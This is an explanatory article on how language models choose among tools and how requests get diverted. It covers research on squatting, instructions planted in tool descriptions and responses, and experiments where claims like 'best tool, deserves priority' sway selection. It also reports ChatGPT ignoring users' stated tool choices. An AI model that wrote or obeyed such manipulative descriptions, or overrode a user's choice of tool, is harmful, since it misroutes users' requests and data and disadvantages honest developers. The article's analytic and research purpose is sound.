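# Prompt hijacking of tool calls: how requests meant for one plugin can be routed to another

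## How does a language model decide which tool gets a request?

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT produces text, but it cannot look up today's air fares or reserve a seat by itself. The companies that run such models therefore let them use tools, which are outside programs or services that a model can call while it works on a request. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called third-party tools "plugins" when it introduced them in 2023. A platform is the company or software that runs the model, lists the tools and passes every message between user and tool. When a platform offers several tools at once, the model usually chooses among them, based largely on the tool description, which is the name and text a developer provides to explain what the tool is for.

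The model's choice of tool, called tool selection, determines which company receives the user's request and often some of the user's data. Prompt hijacking means deliberately diverting a request from the tool the user named, or the one an unbiased model would have selected, to something else.

### One flight search, step by step

Suppose a ChatGPT user in the summer of 2023 has installed two travel plugins, one from Kayak and one from an invented rival, FareDesk. The user types, "Find me a cheap flight from Lisbon to Oslo on 14 September."

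*LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) traces what happens to a request of this kind and reprints simplified versions of the two files that Kayak supplied. The manifest is a short file containing the plugin's name, separate descriptions for the model and for human readers, login details and the location of the second file. The second file specifies Kayak's API (application programming interface), the set of requests that Kayak's server accepts from other programs. It lists each operation with a plain-English summary and the data the operation needs.

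Before the user types anything, the platform copies both plugins' descriptions and operations into the model's context, the text it works from when it writes. OpenAI described this in its documentation at the time as a message "invisible to end users", as quoted by a developer in the forum thread *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*.

The model first has to judge whether the request needs a tool at all. In an example from Microsoft's *Use the functions tool*, a program offers the model one function, which returns the time. The model replies to "Hello" directly, but selects the function when the user asks what time it is.

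A flight search needs a tool, and two fit here, so the model compares the user's request with each tool's description and picks one. Kayak's description for the model begins "Search flights, stays & rental cars" and then mentions travel ideas to suit a budget. FareDesk's might mention airline seats at low prices.

Suppose the model picks Kayak. It then finds an operation called searchFlights in Kayak's list, summarized as a search of a route on certain dates. Its entry includes a text field called "origin", with a note that Kayak will approximate the starting point if the request omits it. The model uses such notes to work out what to fill in, in this case Lisbon, Oslo and 14 September. The platform may also send details the user never typed, such as their country and state.

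So far the model has produced only text. The harness is the software around the model that reads its output, runs the tool calls and returns the results. It now sends a request to Kayak's server, which runs the search and sends back a list of fares. The harness adds that list to the context, and the model reads it and writes the answer that the user sees. Iqbal and colleagues point out that the user and the plugin interact directly only in a few steps, such as logging in.

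Current systems use the same loop. OpenAI's programming guide *Function calling* divides it into five steps: the application sends the model a request and the available tools, receives a tool call, runs the code, sends back the output, and receives the final answer. On the second pass, the model gets the tool definitions, the original request and its own call again, along with the output. An application can repeat the loop many times within one task, so the model has earlier results in its context when it makes later choices.

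### The developer writes the deciding text

Kayak wrote the sentence that the model used to judge whether Kayak should get the request. OpenAI designed the system that way. Its launch announcement, quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT's new plugins will deliver real-time stats*, called the model an "intelligent API caller" that works from an API specification and a plain-language description of when to use the API. A developer therefore described the service and also gave its own view of when the model should use it.

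The manifest had one description for the model and another for users. Kayak's two descriptions were identical except for a full stop, but the format didn't require them to match.

OpenAI's *Optimize Metadata* states that ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, decide when to call a tool based on the developer's metadata, which includes names, descriptions and notes on parameters. It advises developers to treat this text "like product copy", to begin descriptions with "Use this when", and to assemble three kinds of test request. For Kayak, a direct request would mention Kayak by name, an indirect one would only express a wish to fly to Oslo, and a negative one would ask for something another tool should handle, such as Oslo's weather. The developer then checks precision (whether the right tool ran) and recall (whether the tool ran when it should have). If the model picks the wrong tool,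 OpenAI recommends rewriting the description. The guide contains no measurements, but OpenAI runs the selection, and its advice would make little sense if wording had no effect.

Descriptions do not decide alone. OpenAI's *User interaction*, in a version from November 2025, lists what the model evaluates when a request comes in:

- the conversation so far, including earlier tool results, stored memories and any stated preference for a tool;
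- mentions of a brand, in the user's request or as a source in search results;
- the tools' metadata;
- whether the user has already connected the app in question.

ChatGPT automatically used an app if the user's request began with the app's name. If the name came later in the sentence, the model treated it as only one more piece of evidence in choosing a tool. If no connected tool was an obvious match, the model used ChatGPT's built-in abilities.

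### Choosing among many tools

The model can read every description when there are two plugins, but with hundreds this becomes slow and expensive, and the model chooses less well. Laravel News' *Laravel AI*, which covers a software framework that added a remedy for this problem, compares agents with four and thirty tools. The agent with four can send all its tool definitions with each request, but with thirty, the definitions become a large fixed overhead and the model chooses less accurately.

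The usual answer is to choose in two steps. A retriever, a separate and cheaper program, first narrows the library to a shortlist, and the language model then picks from the shortlist. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, give the arrangement a formal statement. Let D be the library of tool documents, each with a tool's name, description and API details, and let q be the user's request. One encoder, f, turns the request into a vector (a list of numbers that stands for its meaning), and a second encoder, g, does the same for each document d. A function Sim measures how close two vectors are. In plain notation, the first step is:

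Shortlist(q) = the k documents d in D with the highest Sim(f(q), g(d))

The second step, with E for the language model, is:

Chosen tool = E(q, Shortlist(q))

For the second step, the software joins an opening instruction, the request, the names and descriptions of the k tools, and a closing instruction into one string. In Shi and colleagues' version, the closing instruction requires the model to choose exactly one tool from the list and output only its name.

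In a toy example of these steps, each vector has two numbers. The first rises with talk of flying and the second with talk of prices. (Real encoders use hundreds of numbers, and few of them have such a clear meaning.) The request for a cheap flight becomes (0.8, 0.6). Every vector here has length 1, so cosine similarity, a common choice for Sim, is found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. For Kayak, whose vector is (0.6, 0.8), that gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

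| Tool | Vector of its description | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Kayak | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| FareDesk | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| Currency converter | (0, 1) | 0.60 |
| Supermarket price checker | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 |

With k = 2, the model reads only the descriptions of Kayak and FareDesk and uses them to choose between the two. The string it reads doesn't include the similarity scores, so Kayak's lead of 0.96 to 0.80 is no advantage at this stage, and the model may well choose FareDesk.

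A tool therefore has to make the shortlist and then be chosen from it, and other tools can affect both steps. Suppose a fifth tool joins the library with the vector (0.96, 0.28). Its similarity to the request is about 0.94, so it ranks second and pushes FareDesk off the shortlist. FareDesk can no longer receive this request, even though its developer has changed nothing.

Commercial systems also shortlist tools, though not necessarily by this formula. OpenAI's *Tool search* describes a feature that lets the model search for tools during a task and load their definitions as needed. Only GPT-5.4 and later models support it in the Responses API, OpenAI's interface for programmers. According to Laravel News, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, hosts a similar search.

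### The difference from ordinary software

In an ordinary program, a programmer who wants a flight search writes the name of a particular function or the web address of a particular service, and the call goes there every time. Programmers also describe functions in comments, but these don't affect which function is called, even when two functions have nearly identical comments.

A language model uses a tool's written description to decide whether to send it a request, whereas in ordinary code a comment describing a function doesn't affect which function is called. Iqbal and colleagues identify this reliance on natural language as a source of problems, because a platform can interpret a plugin's description too broadly or too narrowly. The choice also depends on which other tools are installed, so OpenAI advises developers to rerun their test requests from time to time, especially after adding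 tools. Names help only to a limited extent, because OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require a tool's name to be unique only within the developer's own server, so two developers can both offer a tool called search_flights.

Only the choice of tool is loosely determined. Once the model has chosen Kayak's flight search, the harness sends the call to the address in Kayak's files, as any program would. Programmers who build on OpenAI's models can also control the choice themselves with a setting called tool_choice, as OpenAI's *Using tools* explains, and ChatGPT users can select a plugin directly by typing @ and its name.

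A language model receives the platform's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tools' results as a single sequence of text, whereas ordinary software keeps its commands apart from the data it processes. Prompt injection is text that someone places in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Such text can appear in a tool description, a web page or the result of an earlier call.

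### From plugins to apps, and back to plugins

OpenAI began to roll out ChatGPT plugins on March 23, 2023. By June 6, its store held at least 268 plugins, the number Iqbal and colleagues collected for their analysis. OpenAI ended new plugin conversations on March 19, 2024 and shut plugins down fully on April 9, according to *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?* (Timms, 2026), an article on a software vendor's blog.

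Custom GPTs replaced plugins. These are versions of ChatGPT that a user or company sets up for a particular purpose, with its own instructions and reference files. Their builders could connect them to outside services through Actions, which according to Iqbal and colleagues kept a structure similar to that of plugins. However, a user who opened a particular GPT had already limited the choice of services to those its builder had connected.

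Meanwhile, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which models find and call tools. A program that offers one or more tools through MCP is an MCP server, and whoever runs it is the server operator. Drio's *ChatGPT Plugins vs Custom GPTs vs MCP Apps*, also from a vendor, dates the release to November 2024 and OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT support to October 2025. A shared standard lets a developer write one tool description that models from several companies can read.

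OpenAI built its next system on MCP. It introduced apps in ChatGPT in autumn 2025 and began accepting developers' submissions for a public app directory on December 17, according to its announcement, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025). A parallel set of plugins for Codex followed in March 2026. In July, according to Timms, OpenAI renamed the App Directory the Plugin Directory. Alpic's *In ChatGPT Codex merge OpenAI combines apps and plugins* also describes ChatGPT's apps and Codex's plugins merging under one name.

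In 2023, "plugin" meant a single outside service with a manifest. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* now describes a plugin as a package that can contain connected apps, which link ChatGPT to services such as Slack, and skills, which are written instructions for a kind of task. Some plugins contain only skills and don't connect to any outside service.

OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. Its *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives December 11, 2026 as the standard retirement date for affected Enterprise workspaces, and February 11, 2027 for US government-grade (FedRAMP) workspaces and those with an approved deferral. People with personal accounts can no longer create GPTs. Builders who relied on Actions will often have to rebuild them as supported connectors or MCP servers, according to Info Data's *OpenAI manda in pensione i GPT personalizzati. Ecco cosa cambia* (2026).

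ChatGPT still chooses tools on much the same basis as when Kayak filled in its manifest. It uses an installed plugin automatically when the plugin seems relevant to the request. OpenAI requires developers to describe what each tool in the directory does and when to use it. Since May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*, ChatGPT has also used general instructions from each MCP server alongside the tool descriptions, so the model now reads more developer-written text than it did in 2023.

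## Who can divert a request, and when is it a hijacking?

Developers write the text that the model uses to choose a tool, so a rival developer can use that text to divert a request. The platform can divert requests more directly, because it runs the model and passes on every message. Iqbal and colleagues classified these possibilities in 2023 using threat modeling, which involves listing the parties to a system, working out what each could do to the others, and grouping the results by the attacker's goal. They assumed no trust between platform, plugins and users. They also assumed that an outsider could take over any of the three, so even an honest plugin could start diverting requests after a break-in.

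Three of their categories concern diversion. The last column gives the number of plugins in OpenAI's store that showed the potential for each.

| Who diverts | Goal | Methods | Plugins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Take requests intended for a plugin | Answer the request itself; pass it to another plugin; present an invented response | 1 |
| Rival plugin | Take another plugin's requests | Squat on its name; squat on its function; plant instructions in a response | 12 |
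| Rival plugin | Take all requests on a topic | Squat on the topic; plant instructions in a response | 14 |

### What a platform can do

When a user asks for Kayak, the platform can let its own model answer without contacting Kayak. It could also use fares that Kayak returned for earlier requests without telling Kayak or the user. The user might still get a correct answer, but Kayak would lose the request and have no way of knowing.

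The platform can also pass the request to a rival plugin with the same function, or call both plugins. Iqbal and colleagues count calling both as a form of diversion. Kayak still receives the request, but a company the user didn't choose also receives it and learns the user's travel dates.

In the remaining method, the model invents a response and presents it as Kayak's. The one plugin counted in the platform's row of the table comes from a suspected case of this, involving the shopping plugins Uniket and Tira.

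Iqbal and colleagues compare platforms that divert requests to search engines and online marketplaces that favor their own products. They suggest that a platform might want to serve itself, help a partner or harm a particular plugin, and payment from advertisers would be another motive. Language models sometimes make things up, so an invented response can divert a request without any motive. It is a hijacking only if somebody intended it.

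### What a rival plugin can do

A rival plugin can't redirect messages itself, so it has to influence the model or the user. One way is squatting, which means claiming another tool's name, function or topic in a description to receive that tool's requests. A developer squats on a name by copying an existing plugin's name and description, or by building a plugin for a well-known service that doesn't have one yet. A developer squats on a function by writing a description that matches requests for a particular service, for example by mentioning that the plugin recommends products from a certain marketplace. Squatting on a topic means claiming a whole subject, such as travel.

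A plugin that squats on another's name usually has to deceive a person before it can affect the model. In 2023, ChatGPT chose only among plugins that the user had picked and installed from the store. Someone who installs a copy by mistake may also log in through it, so Iqbal and colleagues list name squatting as a way to steal passwords.

A plugin can also plant instructions in its responses. When it answers a legitimate request, it could include text that leads the model to send it later requests too. OpenAI's rules in 2023 prohibited plugins from including instructions for ChatGPT in their responses, but Iqbal and colleagues found several that did so. One of them, AI Agents, returned a field of instructions that helped ChatGPT interpret the rest of the response but did not divert requests from other plugins.

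A plugin can interfere with a request without changing which plugin receives it. If a user asks for a flight and a hotel, a hostile flight plugin could return a false arrival date, and the model would then ask the hotel plugin for the wrong night. The hotel plugin still gets the request, so this isn't a diversion. Iqbal and colleagues put this kind of interference in a separate category that includes two plugins.

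### How the researchers counted

Iqbal and colleagues downloaded the manifest, API specification and privacy policy of each of the 268 plugins in their collection, and added a few later ones. They read the manifests and specifications by hand and noted what each plugin did and what data it collected. When a plugin looked capable of one of the attacks on their list, they installed it in ChatGPT and tried the suspicious function. They did this work in June and July 2023.

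Of the 268 plugins, 12 (about 4.5 percent) could take another plugin's requests, and 14 (about 5 percent) could take a whole topic. Some plugins may be in both groups, so the total may be fewer than 26. These figures don't measure how often ChatGPT sent a request to the wrong plugin. Each plugin counts equally regardless of how many people use it, and the researchers tested only the plugins they already suspected.

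### Four cases from the store

Lexi Shopper recommended products from Amazon and mentioned Amazon in its description. On June 9, 2023, the researchers asked ChatGPT for help with Amazon shopping and told it not to use any third-party service. ChatGPT sent the request to Lexi Shopper anyway. Iqbal and colleagues attribute this to the word "Amazon" in the description. That explanation is plausible but untested, since they don't report trying a version of the plugin without the word.

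The researchers tested two plugins, Jio and Tira, that could both serve the same request. Tira belonged to the beauty shop at tirabeauty.com. Jio came from a separate e-commerce service, jiocommerce.io, which let people buy from several online shops, including Tira's. With both plugins installed, the researchers specified that they wanted to shop from Tira, but ChatGPT sent the request to Jio.

This result could have an innocent explanation, because "Tira" was the name of both a shop and a plugin, and Jio offered access to the shop. A model that took the user to mean the shop could have picked Jio without ignoring the request. Even so, the shop's own plugin was available, and a rival learned what the shop's customer wanted to buy.

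In the Expedia case, the researchers did not name a tool in their requests. Expedia's description for the model contained an instruction, partly in capital letters, to use its plugin for every travel request from any user. The researchers installed the plugin alongside two other travel plugins, Trip.com and Klook, and asked travel questions. ChatGPT used Expedia each time without asking which service they preferred.

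The instruction may have caused this, but Expedia is also a famous travel company and its description fit the questions. A model choosing at random among three plugins would pick Expedia a third of the time. Once the model had used Expedia, the results remained in the conversation and could affect its later choices. A stronger test would have repeated the same questions in new conversations, with and without the instruction.

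The store listed Upskillr twice, with the same name, manifest and API specification, but one copy ran from upskillr.ai and the other from bestviewsreviews.com. The plugin's function matched upskillr.ai's business. The other copy's server didn't respond when the researchers tried it, and they couldn't tell whether its developer meant harm. They also found another duplicated plugin, Scraper.

A duplicate plugin can do damage even if nobody intends it. At the time, ChatGPT crashed the user's session if a plugin failed to respond, so someone who installed the unresponsive copy of Upskillr might well have blamed the real one. The model couldn't have told them apart either, because it had the same text for both.

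Tira's plugin also received requests it couldn't serve. Its description for human readers said it sold beauty products, but its description for the model mentioned only a product search within Tira's marketplace. When the researchers asked for groceries, ChatGPT sent the request to Tira. A plugin can therefore attract requests because of what its description omits, as well as what it explicitly claims.

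### What the cases can support

Each of these cases rests on one or a few conversations with a system that OpenAI has since retired. The peer-reviewed version that Iqbal and colleagues published in October 2024 includes Lexi Shopper and the test of Jio and Tira, but the Expedia and Upskillr cases appear only in the longer version they posted online.

Iqbal and colleagues wrote that the risks could come from bugs, careless practices or badly defined interfaces as well as from malice. In a December 2023 summary of the work, they stressed that plugins "could" do these things and said they had not assessed whether any plugin behaved as an adversary. They also decided against publishing a hostile plugin to test OpenAI's review process, because it might have harmed real users.

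The evidence shows that ChatGPT could send a request somewhere the user had not asked for, since one clear example is enough. It can't show how common diversion was in 2023, and it is even weaker evidence of how common diversion is with today's models and directory.

### OpenAI's reply

Iqbal and colleagues gave OpenAI their findings before publishing them. OpenAI replied that it had determined the issues posed no security risk to the platform. It suggested that they report problems with the model itself, such as invented content and ignored instructions, through a different channel, and they did so. They also urged OpenAI to take the issues seriously because, in their assessment, these put users, plugins and the platform at risk.

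Part of the disagreement may come from the words "to the platform". None of the four cases involved a break-in at OpenAI. When ChatGPT sends Tira's customer to Jio, Tira loses a sale and the customer's data goes to a company it wasn't meant for, but OpenAI's systems keep working. OpenAI's reply is defensible if platform security is defined narrowly, but much less convincing if the platform's job includes delivering requests to the right place, because only OpenAI controlled that step.

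In its March 2023 launch post for plugins, OpenAI reported that its testers had found ways for plugins released without safeguards to carry out prompt injection and misuse the information they received. It said it was using these findings to design restrictions on plugins.

When Iqbal and colleagues informed the companies whose plugins they had examined, they learned that one had already reported its problem to OpenAI, because only OpenAI could fix it. They say OpenAI did not fix it.

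### What the user asked for

Whether anyone can show that a request was diverted depends largely on what the user asked for. OpenAI's advice to developers includes a category of indirect requests, which name no product. These need to be divided further, because some users say how they want the tool chosen and others leave the choice entirely to the model.

**The user names a tool.** Suppose the user types, "Use Kayak to find me a flight to Oslo." If the platform sends the request to FareDesk, it has diverted the request, whichever service is better. Records of the request and of which server received the call are enough to prove it. The user normally has only the record of the request, because the call passes between the platform's server and the plugin's.

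There can be an honest reason for the change, since Kayak's server might be down or Kayak might not cover the route. The platform should then tell the user and offer an alternative, because a silent replacement overrides the user's choice. Names can also be ambiguous, as the test with Tira shows. A hijacking is easiest to prove when the user has selected the plugin directly with an @ sign.

A user can also rule tools out, as the researchers did in the Lexi Shopper test. The same reasoning applies, because any call to a third-party service then contradicts the user's instruction.

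**The user gives a criterion.** Now the user asks for the cheapest flight to Oslo and doesn't name a company. ChatGPT uses FareDesk and reports a fare of €140, while Kayak has the same seat for €118. The user has paid €22 too much, but that alone doesn't show that anyone diverted the request.

The model had to pick a tool before it received any fares. It could read both tools' descriptions, and perhaps only FareDesk's promised low prices. An unbiased model with the same information could have made the same choice. Any developer can also put the word "cheapest" in a tool's description and gain an advantage when users ask for the cheapest fare.

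Anyone arguing that a request was diverted would need more evidence. They could query both services at the same moment, because fares change, and agree on what the price includes, such as baggage and booking fees. If FareDesk was consistently more expensive and the platform had past results showing this, choosing FareDesk would be hard to defend. With a criterion such as "best hotel for a family", even the comparison is open to dispute.

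Calling both plugins would often serve this user best, since the model could then compare actual fares. If the user had asked for Kayak alone, calling both would give information to a rival that shouldn't have it.

**If the user expresses no preference** and just asks for a flight to Oslo, either plugin is an acceptable choice, so only a pattern across many requests can reveal a bias toward one of them.

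Suppose a researcher sends 100 differently worded flight requests, each in a new conversation, and FareDesk receives 70 of them. If the two plugins were equally suitable and the model chose between them evenly, the probability of FareDesk receiving at least k out of n requests would be:

P(at least k of n) = [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k requests out of n. For 70 out of 100, the probability is about 1 in 25,000. For 7 out of 10, the same share, it is 176/1,024, or about 1 in 6. A handful of conversations like those in the 2023 study is therefore too few to settle the question when the user has no preference.

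The larger test shows that the model doesn't choose evenly, but not why. FareDesk may get 70 percent of the requests because it covers more airlines. To check, the researcher can keep both services unchanged and remove one sentence from FareDesk's description, preferably one that contains no information about the service. If FareDesk's share then falls to 52 out of 100, that sentence is the likely reason. Chance alone would produce a difference that large, in either direction, in slightly fewer than 1 in 100 such comparisons.

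This kind of diversion can still matter a lot to the companies. If users make a million flight requests a month, an increase in FareDesk's share from 52 to 70 percent would give it 180,000 requests a month that Kayak would otherwise have received, and no individual user would have reason to complain.

### Where fair competition ends

OpenAI asks developers to explain when the model should use their tools, so trying to win requests through a description can't be misconduct in itself. FareDesk competes fairly if it truthfully writes that it searches budget airlines and shows the full price with baggage. The model can compare those facts with the user's request and with what Kayak offers.

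The clearest violations are false statements, such as a copied name, a claim to be another company's official plugin, or a promise of a function the tool doesn't have. OpenAI's current rules for plugins prohibit impersonation and misleading or copycat designs, and require names and descriptions to be clear and accurate. OpenAI also tells developers to avoid overly generic names, especially single dictionary words with no explicit tie to their brand. "Flights" would be an example, since a user who types that word probably has no company in mind.

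Instructions to the model are harder to judge. The 2023 plugin policy banned irrelevant, unnecessary or deceptive terms and instructions, but developers disagreed about what that covered. In the forum thread *Plug-in Policies (irrelevant, unnecessary, or deceptive terms or instructions)*, one developer considered it reasonable for Expedia to tell the model how to present its results. The same developer had found that ChatGPT sometimes presented a near match as exactly what the user had asked for, and that an instruction in the plugin's response often fixed this. The developer asked OpenAI to clarify whether the policy allowed such instructions.

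One test is whether a sentence would help a person choosing among the tools on the user's behalf. "Covers 40 budget airlines" would help, and so would a note that the results are approximate. An order to use Expedia for every travel request would not, because it gives no reason to prefer Expedia for any particular trip. A model that followed it would stop comparing tools, and if Trip.com and Klook each added the same order for their own plugins, the three orders would cancel out and the user would gain nothing. By this test, Expedia's instruction went beyond fair competition. Expedia may not have intended to take its rivals' requests, though, since it may only have wanted to make sure that ChatGPT used the plugin at all.

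The test gives a different result for Lexi Shopper. Its description mentioned Amazon because it did recommend products from Amazon, which is useful to know. ChatGPT was at fault, because the user had ruled out third-party services. Jio's offer to sell Tira's products may have been equally accurate. Once the user has named a tool, a rival's description should have no influence. The platform can ensure this by sending the request directly to the named tool, without asking the model to compare descriptions.

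A platform can also compete fairly with plugins. If the user has no preference and ChatGPT can answer a question well by itself, the platform doesn't have to send the request to a plugin. The platform hijacks the request when it overrides the user's explicit choice of tool, or when it claims to choose on the user's behalf but favors a service for its own reasons.

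## How much does a tool's wording sway the choice when nobody is attacking?

A tool can receive far more than an equal share of requests even if no developer is trying to take them from a rival. Anyone looking for hijacking needs to know how large this imbalance is. The test with 100 flight requests, for example, compared FareDesk's share with an even split between two equally suitable tools, but in experiments with such tools, models seldom split requests evenly.

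### Measuring an uneven split

In *BIASBUSTERS*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) assembled ten groups of five tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for APIs. The tools in each group do the same job, such as forecasting the weather or translating text. For each group, they had GPT-4 write 100 requests that any of the five tools could serve, and they checked the groups and requests by hand. They gave every request to each of seven models five times, rotating the list so that each tool came first once.

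Their measure of API bias is the share of selections that would have to move to make the split even. If K is the number of tools in a group and Pᵢ is the share of selections that tool i receives, then:

API bias = ½ × ( |P₁ − 1/K| + |P₂ − 1/K| + … + |P_K − 1/K| )

Suppose five equal tools receive 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10 percent of the selections. An even share is 20 percent, so the first tool is 40 points above it and the other four are each 10 points below. These differences add up to 80, and the bias is half of that, or 40 percent. The formula halves the sum because each selection that moves from one tool to another would otherwise count twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. With five tools, the bias reaches its maximum of 80 percent when one tool receives every selection.

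Position bias uses the same formula, but Pᵢ is the share of selections that goes to whichever tool is in place i on the list. Rotating the list separates the two biases. A model that always picked the first tool listed would give each tool a fifth of the selections, so its API bias would be zero and its position bias 80 percent.

| Model | API bias | Position bias | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
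| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.0% | 32.5% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 30.6% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33.1% | 42.3% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.0% | 16.8% | 24.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 32.0% | 33.6% | 32.8% |
| ToolLLaMA | 27.7% | 39.1% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 24.9% | 50.4% | 37.7% |

API bias, the share of selections that would have to move for a fair split, ranges from 25 to 37 percent. Luck explains little of this, since choosing at random would produce a score of only about 4 percent over 500 runs. Blankenstein and colleagues conclude that the share is roughly 30 to 40 percent, but that range comes from the last column, which averages two different biases and so doesn't measure a share of selections. The range also leaves out Qwen3 235B.

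Five of the seven models mostly favored the same tools; GPT-3.5-turbo and ToolLLaMA were the exceptions. A tool that one company's model rarely picks may therefore do badly with other companies' models too. The imbalance also depended on the task. Every model heavily favored a single tool for converting addresses to map coordinates, but the models spread their choices more evenly among tools that identify languages.

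The researchers matched the tools by function, not by speed, price or reliability, so these figures don't show whether users got a worse service.

### Editing one of two identical tools

Real tools differ in many ways, so we can't tell from their shares of calls which difference matters. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, avoided this problem by listing the same tool twice. They took 258 test cases from a standard benchmark of tool use, each with a request and one suitable tool. They added a copy of the tool to each case and edited only the copy's description. They then ran every pair in both orders and counted how often the model called each version correctly.

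The table shows how many correct uses the edited version received for each correct use of the original. The two models are OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model.

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the best tool and deserve priority | 7.48 | 7.84 |
| Claim of active maintenance | 4.28 | 1.76 |
| Longer text | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| Claim that OpenAI trusts the tool | 1.31 | 1.06 |
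| Claim of 100,000 users | 1.29 | 1.01 |
| Example of use | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| Professional tone | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Casual tone | 1.09 | 0.95 |
| Added translation | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| Several of these edits together | 12.19 | 11.22 |

When several edits to a tool's description were combined, GPT-4.1 used the edited version correctly in 75.6 percent of trials and the original in 6.2 percent. The edits barely changed how often it succeeded overall, since it used at least one version correctly in 80.6 percent of trials, compared with 81.0 percent when both descriptions were identical.

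The researchers then tried the edits on ten models, and claiming that a tool was the best and deserved priority worked on all of them. On average, the models correctly used the tool with that claim in 81.8 percent of trials and the original in 7.3 percent. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, never used the original correctly in these pairs. ToolACE-2-8B, a small open model, was less sensitive and used the edited version about 3.4 times as often as the original.

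The more than tenfold gain from combining edits carried over less well. Across the ten models, the combined version had an advantage of about 3 to 1. With o4-mini the advantage was only 1.2 to 1, even though the combined version included the priority claim that worked so well by itself. The researchers had chosen which edits to combine by testing them on GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, so the gain may be partly specific to those two models.

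The priority claim resembles Expedia's 2023 instruction to use its plugin for every travel request. The experiment makes it more plausible that this instruction diverted requests from Trip.com and Klook, but can't confirm it because the researchers used later models. The paired tools were also identical apart from the edit, so an edit probably has less effect when tools differ in other ways.

### Praise compared with facts

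Developers often praise their products without telling a model what to do. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested how two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, respond to praise that makes no checkable claim. Wang fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. The two descriptions in each trial gave the same core facts, and neutral filler made them equally long. One could also contain a superlative, a claim of popularity, an endorsement from unnamed experts or a promise of happy users.

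All four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share from 53 to 96 percent with nano and from 47 to 90 percent with mini. One superlative added 31 points with nano and 39 with mini. A checkable fact, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, added 28 points with nano and 40 with mini. A developer could therefore gain about as much from a superlative as from a checkable fact.

Blankenstein and colleagues found no clear link between promotional words and popularity among the 50 real tools they studied. The two results are compatible because the real descriptions differed in many other ways, which could hide the effect of a few promotional words.

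Wang also tested praise on a tool with a limit that made it unable to do the task. Neither model ever picked the tool when the limit concerned a region or a language. When the limit was a number, praise raised the rate at which nano picked it from 16 to 51 percent, and the rate for mini from 0 to 21 percent. In one task, the user had a 300 MB file and the tool accepted only 5 MB. Nano picked it in half of the trials without praise and in 80 percent with praise. These choices hurt the user as well as the rival developer.

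These results are provisional because two independent raters haven't finished checking that the praise contains no factual claims. Wang also separated numeric limits from the others only after seeing the data. On three subject areas held back for a final test, the combined praise still added 35 points with nano and 31 with mini, but no single kind of praise had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple tests. In an earlier, less controlled experiment, all five models favored sales copy over a neutral description, choosing it from about 68 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to about 95 percent for DeepSeek-V3.

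### Names and input fields

Input fields, such as Kayak's "origin", also vary widely between tools. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026), Li, Qiao and Gao found 169 tools named send_email in a collection of 367,174 MCP tools, with 78 different sets of fields among them. In August and September 2026, they tested whether such differences affect selection by GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus.

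In each comparison, the tools differed only in the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the input fields. The researchers separated the effect of that difference from the effect of list order with this formula:

Probability of choosing tool i = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / [exp(βx₁ + γ₁) + … + exp(βxₘ + γₘ)]

Here m is the number of tools on offer, and xᵢ is 1 if tool i has the version under test and 0 if it has the alternative. β measures the effect of that version, and γᵢ measures the effect of position i in the list. Using the tested version multiplies the odds of selection (the chance of selection divided by the chance of rejection) by exp(β), so the wording makes no difference if β is zero.

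Among the effects that the researchers could distinguish from zero with three tools on offer, the median size of β was 3.82 for input fields and 1.48 for server names. A β of 3.82 multiplies the odds by about 46, which would turn an even choice between two tools into a 98 percent chance of choosing one of them. A β of 1.48 would make that chance 81 percent. Tool names had a detectable effect in 6 of 29 comparisons. Descriptions that explained the inputs or outputs helped in 21 of 30 comparisons and never detectably hurt.

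When researchers renamed an email tool's "to" field "recipient_id", models chose the tool over an otherwise identical rival only 1 to 10 percent of the time, depending on the model. With the name "receiver", they chose it 35 to 51 percent of the time. The difference is probably because "recipient_id" suggests an account number, while the user had given an email address. The drop disappeared when the researchers added the same explanation of the field to both tools. A developer could therefore lose nearly all requests to a rival by naming a field without considering how the name affects selection.

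### Why every developer has a reason to promote

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr recognized early that this sensitivity would affect competition (*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, 2024). They wrote web pages for invented products and descriptions for news and flight plugins, and tested them on the search services Bing Copilot and Perplexity and on GPT-4 and Claude 3 models. Some of the pages contained hidden instructions, but for plugins, extreme claims about the tool and its rivals were enough to sway the model's choice. The best of these descriptions made a model up to 7.2 times as likely to choose the plugin as a comparable competitor.

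Mild praise did not help the plugins in 2024, but it had a large effect on the models in Wang's study. The models may have changed, or the earlier ones may have had more information to choose by, because the news plugins drew on different sources, such as the BBC and CNN. Neither study used the other's design, so the cause is uncertain.

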